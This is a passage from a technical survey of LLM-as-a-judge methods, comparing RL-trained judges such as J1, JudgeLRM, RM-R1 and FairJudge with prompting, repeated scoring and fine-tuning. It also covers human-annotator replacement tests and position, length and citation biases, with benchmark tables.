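Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges, which score each answer separately and so cannot have a position bias. The training needed no human scores, because the judge earned a reward if it gave the better answer of a pair the higher score. These judges ranked more pairs correctly than the pairwise judges got right in both orders (69.3% against 65.2% for Qwen3 32B), but they gave 13.0% of pairs a tie. If a tie counts as half right, the pointwise judges scored 71.9%, 75.8% and 75.9% for the three models tested, while the pairwise judges averaged 72.6%, 74.4% and 76.5% over the two orders. By this measure, the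 two formats are about equally good at telling answers apart. When two answers are hard to tell apart, a pairwise judge's verdict tends to depend on their order, while a pointwise judge tends to give them equal scores.

### J1, JudgeLRM and RM-R1

Three projects from the spring of 2025 compared RL with other training on the same base models.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. About 5,000 came from mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The other 17,000 came from real chatbot requests, which have no single right answer. For each of these, a language model wrote a slightly different request and a good answer to it, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original.

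*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed reward, with 100,000 comparisons from JudgeLM in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10. The judge gets 1 point for the right format and 2 for ranking the two answers as GPT-4 did, or loses 1.5 for ranking them differently. It gets up to 1 more for scores close to GPT-4's, and 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, a judge that gives 7 and 5 earns 3.6, while one that gives 9 and 5 earns 3.8, although both miss the first score by one point. This encourages the judge to spread its scores out. Removing the rewards for closeness and for wide gaps lowered F1 on human labels by 4.7 points.

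In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge to imitate about 8,700 explanations by stronger models, then trained it with RL on existing preference data for chat, code and mathematics. Following its prompt, the judge classifies each task as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the answers. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion and applies it.

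| Judge and base model | Test | Prompted only | SFT or DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of five benchmarks | 48.3 | 56.2 (DPO) | 61.9 |
| J1, Llama 3.3 70B | Average of five benchmarks | 64.3 | 73.2 (DPO) | 75.0 |
| J1, Qwen3 32B | Average of five benchmarks | 77.3 | not tested | 80.8 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen2.5 3B | PandaLM, F1 on human labels | 51.6 | 66.1 (SFT) | 72.1 |
| JudgeLRM, Qwen2.5 7B | PandaLM, F1 on human labels | 59.8 | 68.0 (SFT) | 75.1 |
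| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 32B | RewardBench | 85.8 | 90.9 (SFT) | 91.4 |

RL did better in every row, but its lead over other kinds of training was much smaller than its lead over prompting. The gain over prompting also depends on the base model. Qwen3 32B already reasons before it answers, and J1 training added only 3.5 points to its average. On JudgeBench the gain was 0.6 points, or two pairs out of 350.

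The J1 comparison is the fairest test of the training method, because the DPO judge also reasoned before its verdict and learned from the same data. RL beat DPO by 5.7 points for the 8B model and 1.8 for the 70B model. In the other two projects, the SFT judges did not reason first. JudgeLRM's explained its scores only after giving them, and RM-R1's gave only a verdict. Part of RL's lead over SFT may therefore come from reasoning that SFT could also have taught.

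RM-R1's other tests support this. Averaged over the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a judge trained on verdicts alone scored 77.4. A judge trained to imitate the teacher's explanations scored 79.2 with about a tenth of the data, and adding RL raised this to 81.2. So about half of the gain over verdict-only training came from imitation.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that RL alone is insufficient, but it produced the largest single gain in their own results. On RewardBench, RL without any teacher raised the prompted model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Better instructions during training raised it to 90.8, and starting from the teacher's explanations added the last 0.6 points. The explanations may have done more to stabilize training. In runs with a 14B model, the reward rose steadily with the explanations but fell sharply near the end of training without them.

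A judge trained by RL can still specialise too narrowly. The RM-R1 paper reports that JudgeLRM 7B averaged 64.3 across three benchmarks, the lowest of all the judges with a published average. The RM-R1 judge built on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size averaged 73.9. JudgeLRM had learned only from GPT-4's scores for one collection of chatbot answers, much like the SFT judges of 2023.

### Newer judges and stronger ordinary models

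Several later papers also train judges with RL. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge write and run code, so that it can count words or check a calculation instead of estimating. Training starts directly from the base model, without a teacher model. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of selected examples to teach the judge to reason, then improves that reasoning with RL, either on fixed examples or on new evaluations that the judge writes during training. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of GRPO designed for judges.

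General-purpose models have probably made more difference. In 2025, the best J1 judge averaged 80.8 on the five benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for OpenAI's o3 and 78.4 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model. On JudgeBench, however, J1 scored 71.4% and o3 scored 75.7%. GPT-5 later reached 84.9% in the tests of the fine-tuned judge FARE. Even the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B, an eighth of J1's size, reached 84.0% in Subramanian's comparison when it reasoned first. That figure averages the two orders of the answers, though, while J1's counts only pairs it judged correctly in both. A team choosing a judge today should compare an RL-trained one with a current reasoning model under a good prompt, since the 2025 baselines are easy to beat.

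### FairJudge

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, combined all three kinds of training to make a judge less biased and more consistent. They built 16,000 training examples from JudgeLM's records and trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that also accepts images, in three stages:

1. **SFT** teaches the judge to apply an explicit rubric and write its reasoning before the judgment.
2. **DPO** uses pairs of judgments in which the better one follows the rubric and the worse one reacts to the answers' order, length or formatting.
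3. **GRPO** aims to make pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts agree.

The table gives macro F1 for the 8B model when one stage is left out.

| | PandaLM (human labels) | JudgeLM (GPT-4 labels) | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 54.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Without SFT | 68.7 | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 |
| Without GRPO | 69.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| All three stages | 72.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

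Any two stages produce most of the improvement on the human labels, where GRPO adds 2.7 points. On FairJudge's own benchmark, GRPO raises macro F1 by 7.9 points but agreement with the correct verdicts by only 2.7. Ties are rare but weigh heavily in macro F1, so much of the F1 gain may come from recognising a few more of them.

The judge's pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts matched on 65.5% of the benchmark after training, a modest gain from 60.6% before. They still contradicted each other on about a third of the items. The design of the reward may be one reason. Although it is called a "consistency reward", it compares each output with the known scores and never compares the judge's outputs with each other. For example, if the known scores are 7 and 6, the judge earns the full 2 points for preferring the first answer. If it then scores both answers 6, it earns 1 point for the first score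 and 2 for the second, although the equal scores contradict its verdict.

The paper's tables offer no direct evidence about bias because they do not report how often verdicts change with the answers' order, length or formatting. Higher agreement is therefore the only sign that the DPO stage worked as intended.

JudgeLRM measured position bias in each direction. After RL, the 7B judge kept its verdict on 84.5% of pairs when the answers were swapped, up from 77.1%. The share of cases in which it favoured the first answer fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while the share favouring the second stayed at about 10%. The judge became more consistent overall, but its remaining errors leaned more towards the second answer, which is why it helps to look at each direction separately. The reward did not require correct verdicts in both orders.

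### Subjective criteria

Reinforcement learning needs a correct verdict to compare the judge's verdict with. For an essay or a piece of advice, the "correct" verdict is either somebody's opinion or a label that follows from how the training data was made. JudgeLRM and FairJudge learned from GPT-4's scores, RM-R1 partly from existing preference data, and J1 from answers to altered requests. J1's method teaches the judge to notice when an answer misses what the user asked for, but not which of two good answers people would prefer.

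J1's results fit this description. One of its five benchmarks, PPE, has a half with objectively correct answers and a half with people's votes on chatbot answers in more than 121 languages. Whitehouse and colleagues report the first half separately, and the result for the votes follows from the overall average:

| Base model | Gain on objectively correct answers | Gain on human votes |
|---|---|---|
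| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5 | about +3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.2 | about +0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | +10.3 | about +0.3 |

The last column weights the two halves equally. If they are weighted by size instead, the two larger models show a small loss. Training on J1's data made these models considerably better at spotting wrong answers but hardly changed how well they predicted people's preferences. Voters often disagree, which limits how far any judge can improve on the preference half, but the two base models predicted only about 66% of the votes correctly.

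RM-R1 shows a similar split even though its training data included ordinary chat preferences. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 95.2% on reasoning tasks and from 74.3% to 83.1% on hard chat pairs, many of which contain a deliberate flaw. On ordinary chat pairs, where there was little left to gain, its accuracy went from 95.8% to 95.3%. RL without the teacher's explanations lowered it to 92.5%.

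The best evidence for transfer to human opinion comes from JudgeLRM, which was trained on GPT-4's scores and then scored 7 points higher on human labels than the SFT model it was compared with. Its developers sorted 702 of the test cases by application and had a model estimate how many in each group required reasoning to judge. RL added 4.5 points over SFT for entertainment and media, where an estimated 29% of cases required reasoning, and nothing for office software, where an estimated 7% did. The pattern is weak because there are only five groups, but it suggests that RL helps with subjective tasks to the extent that judging them involves checking something.

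In a 2026 conference poster, Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 also provides effective rewards for training other models on tasks without checkable answers. There has been little testing of whether RL judges follow a user's new criteria better than other fine-tuned judges do. It is also unclear whether RL judges stay accurate longer than those other judges as the models they grade improve, since Singh and colleagues tested only SFT and DPO judges.

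### Whether the reasoning causes the verdict

The reward depends on the verdict, but GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole evaluation. It reinforces a false statement in the reasoning as much as the correct verdict that follows. A judge could choose the better answer immediately, write a plausible justification, and earn full reward.

In mathematics, reasoning often does seem to lead the judge to the right verdict. In one published example, J1 compared two answers to a question about the sum of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. It worked out that each number appears in five subsets, multiplied the numbers' sum, 21, by 5 to get 105, and rejected the answer with a different total. Picking the right answer reliably would be hard without such a calculation. RM-R1's accuracy also rose as its developers allowed more tokens for reasoning, from 512 up to 8,192. But length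 alone doesn't seem to help, since giving JudgeLRM a small reward for longer reasoning lowered its F1 by 3.7 points.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended questions. Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 follows its own rubrics faithfully, and illustrate this with two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and rejected one answer partly because it listed vision loss as a symptom. But the disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so the judge reached the expected verdict partly for a doubtful reason. One example also cannot show that the rubric determined the choice.

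FairJudge has a fast mode that skips the reasoning and outputs only the decision. It graded 1,000 items in 79 seconds, compared with almost 17 minutes in full mode. Yang and colleagues say that quality drops only marginally, but they give no accuracy figures for the fast mode. If they are right, the judge can usually reach its verdict without writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning it writes in full mode may have little effect on the verdict.

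To test directly whether a judge's reasoning affects its verdict, a researcher could reverse one finding in the reasoning, leave the graded answers unchanged, let the judge continue, and record how often the verdict changes. The four projects mostly offer sample evaluations instead. Until someone runs such tests, a user who reads a judge's reasoning to learn why an answer failed should check the stated fault against the answer itself.

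## Direct comparisons of the methods on the same test

The results so far come from different judges, datasets and baselines, so their gains cannot be ranked. A few studies have tested several methods, mostly ones that need no training, with the same judge on the same material.

### A criterion, an example and repeated scoring

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) compares changes to a judge that anyone with API access can make. GPT-5.4 graded answers to 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges that covers factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, exact formatting instructions and safety. Each question has four answers, one of them correct. With its built-in reasoning switched off, the judge wrote a short explanation for each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10, using a separate call for each. Lail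 counted a question as right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others, so a tie for the top score was an error.

The baseline was the benchmark's official prompt. The criterion was one extra sentence for each of the five categories. Lail finalized these sentences before running any experiments. For mathematics, Lail told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The example was another question from the same category, with one answer and its score. In repeated scoring, the judge graded each answer eight times and the program averaged the scores.

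| Setup | Accuracy | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Example: a good answer | 72.4% | 1.4 |
| Example: a bad answer | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| Examples: one good, one bad | 72.8% | 1.9 |
| Eight gradings | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight gradings and criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight gradings, criterion and bad answer | 82.6% | 6.8 |

Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The baseline cost 1.3 cents per question, or a third of a cent per answer, and the most accurate setup cost 7 cents per question.

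Adding the one-sentence criterion raised accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the questions but accounted for about 40% of the gain, with accuracy rising from 61.2% to 73.2%. The official prompt asks the judge to consider creativity and level of detail, which matter little in a calculation, so the criterion may have redirected the judge's attention. Accuracy on formatting instructions did not improve with a single grading (34.0% before, 32.1% after). A team with mixed material would also have to know each question's category to choose the right criterion.

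The examples had little effect. An example from a different category gave the same accuracy (72.4%) as a good answer from the same category. With eight gradings, no version of the example changed accuracy by more than 0.5 points. However, most users would choose a different kind of example. GPT-5.4 itself had scored these, so the scores contained no information about how people grade.

Examples graded by people may help more. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding them raised the judge's average alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but the published error counts imply that the validation set had only about 30 questions.

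Adding an example to the criterion and the eight gradings lowered accuracy by 1 point, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model, lost 2.3 points from the same addition, so the example doesn't seem to help. The relative cost of 6.8 for combining all three is too high, because it appears to include gradings by GPT-5.4 mini that weren't used to get the 82.6% accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from ties

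The number of questions that ended in a tie fell from 353 with one grading to 77 with eight, because whole-number scores often match but averages of eight rarely do. Lail had counted every tie as an error.

In the published figures, breaking the ties added about 170 correct picks, but it also raised the number of questions on which the judge put a wrong answer first from about 136 to 243. Roughly 60% of the broken ties therefore went to the correct answer. That is better than chance, so the averages do contain information about quality, but much of the 9.8-point gain comes from the scoring rule.

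Giving partial credit for ties would reduce the gain from eight gradings from 10 points to about 2 to 6. If each tie earned half a point, the expected score from guessing between two tied answers when one is correct, the baseline would score 81.9% and eight gradings 83.7%. If each tie earned a quarter of a point, the expected score from guessing among four answers, the scores would be 76.8% and 82.6%.

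Accuracy also rose in the way one would expect if ties mattered:

| Judge | 1 grading | 2 gradings | 3 gradings | 5 gradings | 8 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

For GPT-5.4, the second grading alone brought more than half of the total gain. Eight gradings raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, where a model should give nearly the same reply every time. Lail attributes the remaining variation to tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

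Repetition helps much less when a judge only picks one of two answers. Such a judge has no tied scores to separate, and it tends to repeat its errors, as the voting tests by Yang, Hou and Yang showed.

For scores on a scale, the expected score also breaks ties and needs only one call, but it requires token probabilities, whereas repeated scoring works with any API. Lail did not test the expected score.

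Eight gradings cost five times as much as one because the provider charged for all eight replies but only once for the prompt. The prompts were only about 576 tokens, so the replies made up most of the cost. With a 10,000-token transcript and replies as long as before, eight gradings would cost only about 1.5 times as much as one at the same prices. Repeated grading may therefore be better value for long material, though nobody has shown that accuracy would improve by the same amount.

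A cheaper model with several gradings can replace a more expensive one. GPT-5.4 mini with the criterion and eight gradings reached 81.5%, the same as GPT-5.4 with eight gradings and no criterion, for about a quarter of the cost. GPT-5.4 nano with eight gradings nearly matched a single grading by GPT-5.4 (71.4% against 71.7%) at 40% of the cost.

Repeated grading reduces the disagreement between models but does not remove it. GPT-5.4 and its mini version chose the same winner on 65.1% of questions with one grading and 78.7% with eight, by which point agreement had almost stopped rising. The two models seem to differ persistently on the remaining fifth.

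Lail also tried making extra calls only where the mini model's scores varied most. This reached 74.9% accuracy on held-out questions at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Running the mini model eight times on every question was cheaper and more accurate.

### Thinking compared with examples, rubrics and references

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested judges with reasoning turned on, which Lail had left off. They used three small Qwen 3 models, which can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first, a mode called thinking. The judges chose between paired answers from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. In direct mode, the researchers also tried labelled examples, a rubric, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining several verdicts.

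The table gives the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters. "Hard chat" consists of pairs with subtle differences or deliberate flaws. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to the baseline.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
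| Several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Three examples | 92.0% | 65.5% | 90.6% | 80.7% | 82.2% | 3.7 |
| Five examples | 93.3% | 68.9% | 91.4% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 5.8 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

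Thinking added 10.5 points on average, more than twice the gain from seven examples. The two smaller models each gained about 10 points. Nearly all of the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement came from hard chat and reasoning, where working through the answers can expose an error. On ordinary chat, thinking added only 1 point. Combining verdicts took three times the compute and added 0.9 points on average, which fits the idea that repeating the judgment does little for pairwise choices.

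The compute figures understate the price of thinking. Thinking adds output tokens, while examples add input tokens, and GPT-5.4's output tokens cost six times as much as its input tokens. At that ratio, thinking could cost up to about six times the baseline, compared with about eight times for seven examples. Caching a fixed set of examples could lower their cost. The compute figure for the reference answer also excludes the work of writing that answer.

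The rubric was the best method for safety, at 95.3% against 87.7% for thinking. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments depend on a policy, which a rubric can supply but reasoning alone can't. This is plausible, but they also wrote a separate rubric for each of the benchmark's subsets. RewardBench puts requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that sound dangerous in different subsets, so some rubrics may have hinted at whether the right answer was a refusal, which is information an ordinary user would not have.

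The published results do not include a test of thinking combined with a rubric. A safety team would want this result most, since thinking could help the judge apply the standard that the rubric supplies. It is also unclear how much of the gain from thinking would remain with larger models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found almost no difference between two levels of reasoning effort, but their judges were stronger and could see the correct answer.

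### Replacing one human label with the judge's

Both benchmarks above have a designated correct answer. Many judging tasks have only human opinions, and people disagree. Omar and colleagues developed AltRA-Test for these cases. It measures whether a judge can take the place of one human annotator without making the labels noticeably less consistent:

1. The program draws a sample of items and takes three human labels for each.
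2. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
3. It replaces one of the three labels on each item, chosen at random, with the judge's label and computes alpha again.
4. It allows alpha to fall by a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), which is a 10% increase in disagreement.
5. It repeats these steps 300 times with new samples. The judge passes if alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

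On the news summaries in SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60, so the margin was 0.04 and the judge had to keep alpha above 0.56. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best prompt gave 0.65 and passed. GPT-5.6 Terra's best prompt gave 0.56, at the limit, and failed because many of the samples fell below it.

The test seems to identify good annotators. On a set of images with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But passing means little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and alpha was that low on three of the real datasets.

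Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 pairs of judge and dataset. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines. They tried a plain prompt, a prompt with five random examples, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over those three, and GEPA, the prompt search described earlier.

| Technique | Pairs that passed | Pass rate |
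|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 75 of 201 | 37.3% |
| Five examples | 71 of 201 | 35.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71 of 201 | 35.3% |
| Vote over the three prompts | 83 of 201 | 41.3% |
| At least one technique | 95 of 201 | 47.3% |

GEPA was run only on open models to save computing costs. It had 19 passes in 101 pairs (18.8%), one fewer than step-by-step reasoning on the same models (19.8%).

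GEPA's search left alpha within 0.01 of its plain-prompt value in 52 of the 72 combinations of open model and text dataset. The search may have found no prompt better than the one it started from, which already contained the guidelines.

The pass rates also don't show some large effects, because a judge can improve greatly and still fail. In one dataset, judges rate how lonely the writer of a text seems on a five-point scale. The human alpha was 0.90, so the margin was only 0.01, and no judge passed. Yet examples raised alpha for all eleven text judges, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 0.32 to 0.59. GEPA raised Llama 3.1 8B's alpha from 0.29 to 0.58. On SummEval, by contrast, examples lowered alpha for all five commercial judges. Examples therefore affected the judges even though pass rates were nearly equal with and without them.

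The effect of examples also varied by model. Adding them raised the number of datasets on which Gemini 3.1 Pro passed from 13 to 16 of 20, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 7 to 5 of 17. Omar and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail results changed after that. For the three Gemini models, high reasoning effort did better than low effort in 10 of 15 cases, but the average improvement was small.

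Selection inflates the 47.3% in the last row. A judge counts as passing if any of up to five techniques passed, and the same 300 items were used to choose the technique and to test it. A judge exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, which would rise to 23% with five independent attempts. The actual chance is lower because the attempts share a model and a set of items. Some of the increase is probably real, since different tasks seem to suit different prompts. Testing each judge's chosen technique on new items would show how much.

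### Training methods on the same human ratings

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of methods that learn from human labels. It compares correcting the judge's scores, adjusting its activations and fine-tuning it with LoRA, all using the same training data. The main judge was Qwen2.5 7B. The 14 tests each had between 216 and about 18,000 training items, nearly all with at least three human ratings.

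Lyu and colleagues wanted the judge to reproduce the whole spread of human ratings, not only the average, so they measured the distance between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.83 when the two do not overlap.

| Method | Average distance | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 0.565 | None |
| Relabelling with a fitted table | 0.393 | Very few |
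| Best score correction | 0.377 | Very few |
| Adjusted activations | 0.352 | Up to 115,000 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.338 | 10.1 million |

The best score correction achieved 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning, without access to the model's weights. This measure favours corrections, though, because matching how people use the scale can reduce the distance from human scores without making the model better at telling good answers from bad ones. Adjusting the activations did improve the ranking of answers, raising the average correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. Lyu and colleagues report lower correlations for several prompting methods, but warn that those methods used far fewer labels, in one case only 30.

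Adjusting the activations trains fewer parameters than LoRA, but it was not always faster. On HelpSteer2, a set of helpfulness ratings, it took about 189 minutes in total, compared with 210 to 240 for LoRA. On another test, it took 238 minutes and LoRA took 111. Adjusting the activations also requires slightly more computation for each verdict, because the model has to repeat some steps.

### The missing experiment

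No published study appears to have compared all four of few-shot examples, prompt search, soft prompts and fine-tuning using the same human labels. Lyu and colleagues left examples, prompt search and soft prompts out of their main comparison. Janusko and colleagues compared their soft prompts only with written rubrics and commercial judges. A team with a few hundred labels therefore has no direct evidence about the best way to use them.

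An experiment could settle this with one open model, since soft prompts and fine-tuning need access to the weights. Every method would start from the same careful guideline and be tested with 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 labels. Labels used to choose a prompt or decide when to stop training would count towards the total. Each condition would need several random draws of labels, because a single draw can be lucky.

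The test material should include one task with correct answers and one that depends on opinion, with at least three human ratings per item. The results above give good reason to expect different methods to do best on the two tasks. About 1,000 items per task would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 3 points if two judges disagree about correctness on 15% of items.

The most important step after grading would be to fit the same simple score correction to every judge, using only labels from that judge's allowance, and report the results before and after. If fine-tuning beats examples before the correction but not after it, its advantage came mainly from a better threshold. Any remaining lead would be evidence that it is better at telling good answers from bad ones. A second test set with newer models' answers and a changed criterion would show which methods still work when the task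 changes.

### The methods side by side

The table combines these comparisons with evidence from earlier sections. Costs are relative to one call to the same model with a short prompt. The labels listed are those needed to apply a method, and checking the result requires additional labels.

| Method | Labels needed | Access to weights | Cost per verdict | Main change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
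| Written criteria | None | No | 1.1–1.3 | Threshold; discrimination if the old prompt left out something important | Moderate; depends on the task |
| Few-shot examples | About 3–10 | No | 1.4 for one, about 8 for seven | Threshold or scale; sometimes discrimination | Mixed |
| Repeated scoring | None | No | 5 for eight short gradings | Random variation | Strong for scores that often tie; small gains for pairwise choices |
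| Expected score | None | No, but needs token probabilities | 1 | Discrimination, mostly by breaking ties | Strong |
| Built-in reasoning | None | No | 1.8 in compute, more in price | Discrimination where answers can be checked | Strong for small models; less clear for large ones |
| Prompt search | About 50 to several hundred | No | Rises with the prompt's length | Threshold or discrimination | Mixed; large gains mainly over weak prompts |
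| Relabelling and pass-rate correction | A few per category to several hundred | No | 1 | Threshold or scale | Strong for fixing misused scales; cannot separate tied answers |
| Probes and adjusted activations | Usually hundreds or thousands | Yes | Slightly above 1 | Scale and discrimination | Limited; mostly small and medium models |
| Soft prompts | Thousands in the main test | Yes | About 1 | Mostly scale; some discrimination | Limited; no comparison with fine-tuning |
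| Fine-tuning by imitation or preference pairs | Thousands to millions, often made by programs or models | Yes | About 1; lower with a smaller model | Discrimination and scale | Strong on familiar material; weaker on new criteria |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands of known verdicts | Yes | Above 1, because the judge writes out its reasoning | Discrimination where answers can be checked | Moderate; weak for matters of taste |

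## Position, length and self-preference biases under each method

If a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or the longer answers may be better. To test for bias, researchers change one feature that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, while keeping their quality the same, and count how many verdicts change.

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into CALM, a systematic test of twelve biases. A language model makes many of the changes, for example by padding an answer or adding an invented book citation. For most biases, the result is a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Because verdicts also vary by chance, they repeated the comparisons without any change. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

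| Judge | Preference pairs: repeated unchanged | Order swapped | Fake citation added | Factual pairs: repeated unchanged | One answer lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 56.6% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 99.4% | 88.4% |

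GPT-4 Turbo changed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed and 14% when nothing changed, so most of its reversals were probably random, while most of ChatGPT's were not. The effect of length looks small partly because one answer in each factual pair was clearly better, so only a strong bias could reverse the verdict. The robustness rate also doesn't show the direction of a bias, and some judges favoured padding while others penalised it.

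### Eleven altered answers to each question

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, compared three prompted judges (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with three fine-tuned ones (JudgeLM, Con-J and CompassJudger-2). They took good answers to 50 questions and had GPT-4o write eleven altered versions of each. One version was wordier, one cited an authority, one contained a factual error, and the others added features such as emotional language or an appeal to popularity. The judges scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, using a detailed rubric.

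GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 for the original answers to 8.78 for wordier ones, 3.94 for those with a false or irrelevant citation, and 4.00 for those with a factual error. Factual errors also cut GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude's from 8.96 to 3.22. Among the fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM still gave wordier answers 8.80 and more elaborate ones 8.82.

The prompted judges thus did not reward padding when they scored answers one at a time. An answer with a false citation or a factual error is worse, so the large drops are not evidence of bias. It is puzzling, though, that GPT-4o gave the altered answers with factual errors an average of 4, because Gao and colleagues had kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o scored it at least 9. The first scoring may have used a different prompt.

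They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions, using either original or altered answers as examples. GPT-4o and JudgeLM then graded its answers to 92 new questions.

| Training examples | GPT-4o's average score | JudgeLM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 original answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 altered answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 original answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 altered answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |

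GPT-4o preferred the model trained on original answers, and JudgeLM slightly preferred the one trained on altered answers. JudgeLM may favor the added features, but there are no human ratings to show which judge was right. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the training data also included 1,000 ordinary examples (8.74 with original answers, 8.79 with altered ones).

On three other sets of questions, replacing a one-line grading prompt with the detailed rubric lowered GPT-4o's average scores by 0.21 to 0.98 points. JudgeLM's averages changed by at most 0.22, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned judges respond weakly to new instructions. With the one-line prompt, GPT-4o scored the model trained on 50 original answers about 0.4 points above the one trained on 50 altered answers. The rubric did not consistently make GPT-4o harsher on the altered style, since this gap narrowed to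 0.24 on one set but widened to 0.81 and 1.17 on the other two.

### Position bias

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper cited earlier, compares a plain prompt with eight ways of reducing bias. Soumik tested five judges on MT-Bench, LLMBar and 375 specially constructed pairs. Most of these pairs should end in a tie, so any preference counts as bias:

bias score = share of verdicts for the feature − share of verdicts against it

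For example, if a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 8, and calls the other 12 ties, its length bias is 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44.

Many verdicts on real answers in MT-Bench depended on the order of the two answers. Treating a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible because no judge had a bias above 0.04 when the two answers were identical, but identical answers are the easiest pairs to recognise as a tie.

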